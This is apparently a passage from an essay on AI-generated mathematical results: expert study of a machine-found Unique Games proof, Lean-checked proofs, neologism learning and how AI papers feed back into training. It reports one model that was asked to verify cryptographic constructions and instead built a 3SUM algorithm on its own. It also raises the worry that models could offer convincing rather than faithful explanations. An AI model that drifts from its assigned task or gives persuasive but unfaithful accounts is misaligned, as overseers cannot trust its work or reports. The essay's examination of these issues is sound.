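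Moshkovitz then spent about three weeks studying the proof with Khot, Johan Håstad, Dor Minzer and other colleagues, and with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By the end of October she had given two talks on it and was calling the new code "Hadamard with a noise test". The Hadamard code is a standard code that, in its simplest form, records whether the sum of each possible selection of a message's bits is odd or even. A noise test compares the code's values at a position and a slightly altered version of it. She planned to explain the proof to other theorists in two hours, spending the first hour reviewing known ideas.

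Some of the strangeness therefore came from the writing. Even so, the code looks like a real addition, because leading experts had nothing quite like it before and took three weeks to learn it. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, rates it as new, meaning that the search found no precedent for the whole construction, though its parts may be classical. An addition that people can learn that quickly does not leave a lasting gap between a model's concepts and ours, because human concepts change too.

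The experts' reliance on Astra complicates this. Moshkovitz asked it what one part of the proof achieved, and it assembled the answer from claims scattered through the paper. A model that explains a proof could give people a version they find believable instead of the idea that makes the proof work, like the reporter that tells people what they would conclude from the vault's camera. Mathematicians are better protected than the vault's owner because they can check whether the explanation leads to a complete proof.

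Xie examined 38 of the 372 groups of problems in the release, chosen for their prominence. The manuscripts repeatedly applied established methods in new settings. One, for example, uses a 1983 theorem about continuous maps to settle a question about an infinite group. Several constructions were rated new, but Xie found no new theory on the scale of the largest ones that people have built. These ratings are provisional and rest on readings by AI, which may make an unfamiliar device look less new by describing it in familiar terms.

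Xie also describes a better test, which is to reuse an idea. One of the manuscripts uses a lemma about simplifying logical formulas to show that a certain problem needs large circuits if they have only three layers. Xie reports extending the result to circuits with any fixed number of layers. Extending an idea is hard without understanding it, but an extension is evidence of human understanding only to the extent that a person does the work.

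### Minimum spanning trees and the share of counterexamples

A minimum spanning tree is the set of links that connects a network with the shortest total length. *Constant-Round Massively Parallel Algorithms for Approximate MSTs in Metric Spaces* (2026) studies how to find nearly shortest trees by splitting the work among many machines. The paper reports that its authors developed the ideas behind two of its theorems through discussions with GPT-6 Astra, then verified everything themselves.

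The authors could check the proofs, so people could evidently understand these ideas. But the authors' statement is about where the ideas came from, and a person can follow a proof easily whether it combines old concepts or introduces a new one.

Four results are a small sample, and the best documented, the unit distance disproof, is a counterexample. Gowers at first mistakenly thought the model had proved the conjecture, and he spent the evening wondering whether mathematicians might soon be obsolete. He was relieved to learn the next morning that it was a disproof, because a proof seemed to require a major new idea, whereas a model might find a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky.

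OpenAI's October release makes that relief harder to justify. Of the 38 groups of problems that Xie examined, counterexamples settled only a minority, including Hadwiger's conjecture and two of Kaplansky's. Proofs settled many of the others, including the Unique Games Conjecture. The share settled by counterexamples may be different among less prominent problems, and it does not measure how new the concepts are. A counterexample can also draw on deep theory, as the one for unit distances did.

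### Proofs without readers

People no longer have to understand a proof to know it is correct. A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of a formal proof. Somebody still has to read the theorem's statement and the definitions it uses to make sure the theorem means what it should, but nobody has to read the rest. The Unique Games proof came with a Lean version before any outside expert had understood the argument.

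Machine-written formal proofs can be very long. *Beyond the Library* (2026) describes a formal version of the disproof of the unit distance conjecture that has 14,831 lines, while another system's version has about 33,000. Both take two older theorems as given, and the team behind the shorter version checked by hand that the theorems were stated correctly.

Like an outcome reward, a proof checker accepts any valid argument, whether or not a person would find it natural. But any new concept in a formal proof needs an exact definition in terms of earlier ones, so a reader can always trace it back to familiar mathematics. The chain of definitions may be very long, though, and an exact definition doesn't necessarily explain why the concept is useful.

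Wood expects that it will often be easier for AI to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one, and she thinks mathematicians are not prepared for this. Proof checkers help with this problem, but checking that a proof is correct does not help anyone understand it. In a statement that Aaronson reprints, a group of mathematicians who had advised OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion, of the process of human understanding".

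Understanding takes time that people may not be willing to spend. Wang says the digested unit distance proof was fairly easy to verify because it was short, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Aaronson worries that explaining messy AI proofs could be thankless and barely credited work. Leading experts had strong reasons to spend weeks on the Unique Games proof, but few people will do that for an ordinary paper.

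### What a finished proof leaves out

Even a readable proof reveals little about the concepts the model used to find it, because models write papers for people, and people then make them more readable. OpenAI's staff used its Codex software to improve the exposition of the unit distance proof. Alman and Vassilevska Williams generated some slightly faster algorithms with Claude but left them out of their paper because they were much more complicated. The published record therefore favours ideas that people can follow and questions that people thought to ask, whose answers have to be stated in human terms.

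Reasoning transcripts are somewhat better evidence. In the unit distance transcript, the model wrote that the enormous degree of some constructions might be "not just an annoyance but a source of possible counterexamples". Shankar found that it went quickly through ideas from many parts of mathematics, then worked quite methodically once it reached the crucial one. This sounds like a mathematician at work, but Gowers points out that a lot of further thought may lie behind each step the model writes down. If the model has its own way of judging which approaches are promising, that judging could happen in its internal activity and appear in the transcript only as a choice to continue with one of them.

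The 3SUM algorithm is a real example of this concern. An Anthropic employee asked the model to verify and improve some cryptographic constructions. The model instead developed the algorithm, over a session of 16 million output tokens with no human input. The finished paper explains why the algorithm works but not what led the model to it.

### Neologism learning

One way to understand the concepts a model has learned is to give it new words for them. Hewitt describes this method, called neologism learning, in *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models*, and developed it with Robert Geirhos, Oyvind Tafjord and Been Kim. They argue that human language has too few words for what models learn. With this method, the model tries to describe the concept itself, whereas four grandmasters had to infer AlphaZero's ideas from examples.

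The researchers begin with example responses that share some property. They add an invented word to the model's vocabulary and attach a request such as "Give me a ~concept answer" to each prompt. Training then adjusts the list of numbers that represents the new word until the model responds to the request with answers like the examples. The rest of the network stays frozen, so the word can only draw on abilities the model already has.

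Next, the researchers ask the model what the word means, a step they call self-verbalisation. To test the answer, they replace the invented word in the request with the model's definition and check whether it produces the same behaviour. They call this plug-in evaluation.

In an early experiment, Hewitt and his colleagues trained a new word on very terse, single-sentence answers. When they asked the model, Gemma-3-4B, for synonyms of the word, it gave "lack". They then asked for "a lack answer" to a request for a tiramisu recipe, and the model replied with little more than a list of ingredients, although the synonym had at first looked like a failure. Asking for a single-sentence answer did not produce the same terse tone, so "lack" described the behaviour better than the researchers' own phrase. It also worked to some extent on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Hewitt calls such words machine-only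 synonyms.

Longer definitions were easier to understand. For a word trained on incorrect answers, Gemma once wrote that such responses show a complete lack of understanding of the prompt. Another time, it described them as cut off, missing words or random, which is a less accurate description of incorrect answers.

Plug-in evaluation shows that a definition works for a model, but not that it works for people. "Lack" passes the test but would mislead almost any human reader, much as some captions in the picture game had meanings that only the two networks shared. A stricter test would check whether people given the definition could pick out new examples of the concept. People also already understood the properties in these experiments, such as terseness. Hewitt says researchers do not yet know under what conditions models can describe what they have learned in this way.

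In mathematics, researchers could collect unfinished arguments that a model pursued but experts would have abandoned. They could train a new word on these arguments, ask the model to define it, and give the definition to mathematicians. If the mathematicians then got better at predicting which new arguments the model would pursue, they would have learned something about how it finds proofs. If they didn't improve, the definition might be poor, or the concept might be hard for people to use.

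### The loop back into training

Researchers are already building on AI-made results. Sawin, for example, improved the exponent for unit distances, and Xie extended the result on circuits. AI also contributes to papers that people publish under their own names. For instance, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra helped write *Linear Single-Source Shortest Path, Almost* (2026) and helped with some of its proofs.

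Later models will probably learn from papers like these. The unit distance proof depended on earlier human work, and Wang thinks the model's reasoning probably drew on papers by Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna. Wood notes that OpenAI's paper did not properly cite closely related work, and he expects people to publish many papers with ideas that an AI suggested. It will become hard to tell which concepts in the literature came from people.

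Whether people have worked through an idea matters more for keeping human concepts in use than where the idea came from. A model trained on Moshkovitz's explanation of the new code would learn it in terms that connect it to the Hadamard code and the rest of her field. It would learn the same theorem from the original manuscript and its Lean version alone, but with far fewer of those connections.

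The balance between familiar and unfamiliar concepts depends on how papers get into the training data. Suppose half of all new proofs use familiar concepts and half do not, and that human reviewers accept 90% of the familiar proofs and 30% of the others. The accepted papers are then 75% familiar. If the next generation of models writes proofs in those proportions and faces the same reviewers, the share rises to 90%. With a proof checker that accepts every correct proof, the share would stay at 50%. Real reviewers might reject some valuable new concepts, but they pull the literature towards what people understand. That pull will weaken if the number of papers grows faster than the number of people who can read them, or if reviewers leave the reading to AI.

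Models seem unlikely to lose human concepts entirely, because the older literature can stay in their training data, which also protects against most forms of model collapse. It is easier to imagine those concepts falling out of use. Moshkovitz still thinks the Unique Games Conjecture may have a proof that uses the half-space code, which she considers more natural, but researchers have less reason to look for another proof now that one exists. If nobody does, later models may be trained on many papers that build on the machine's code and few that show what the half-space code could have done.
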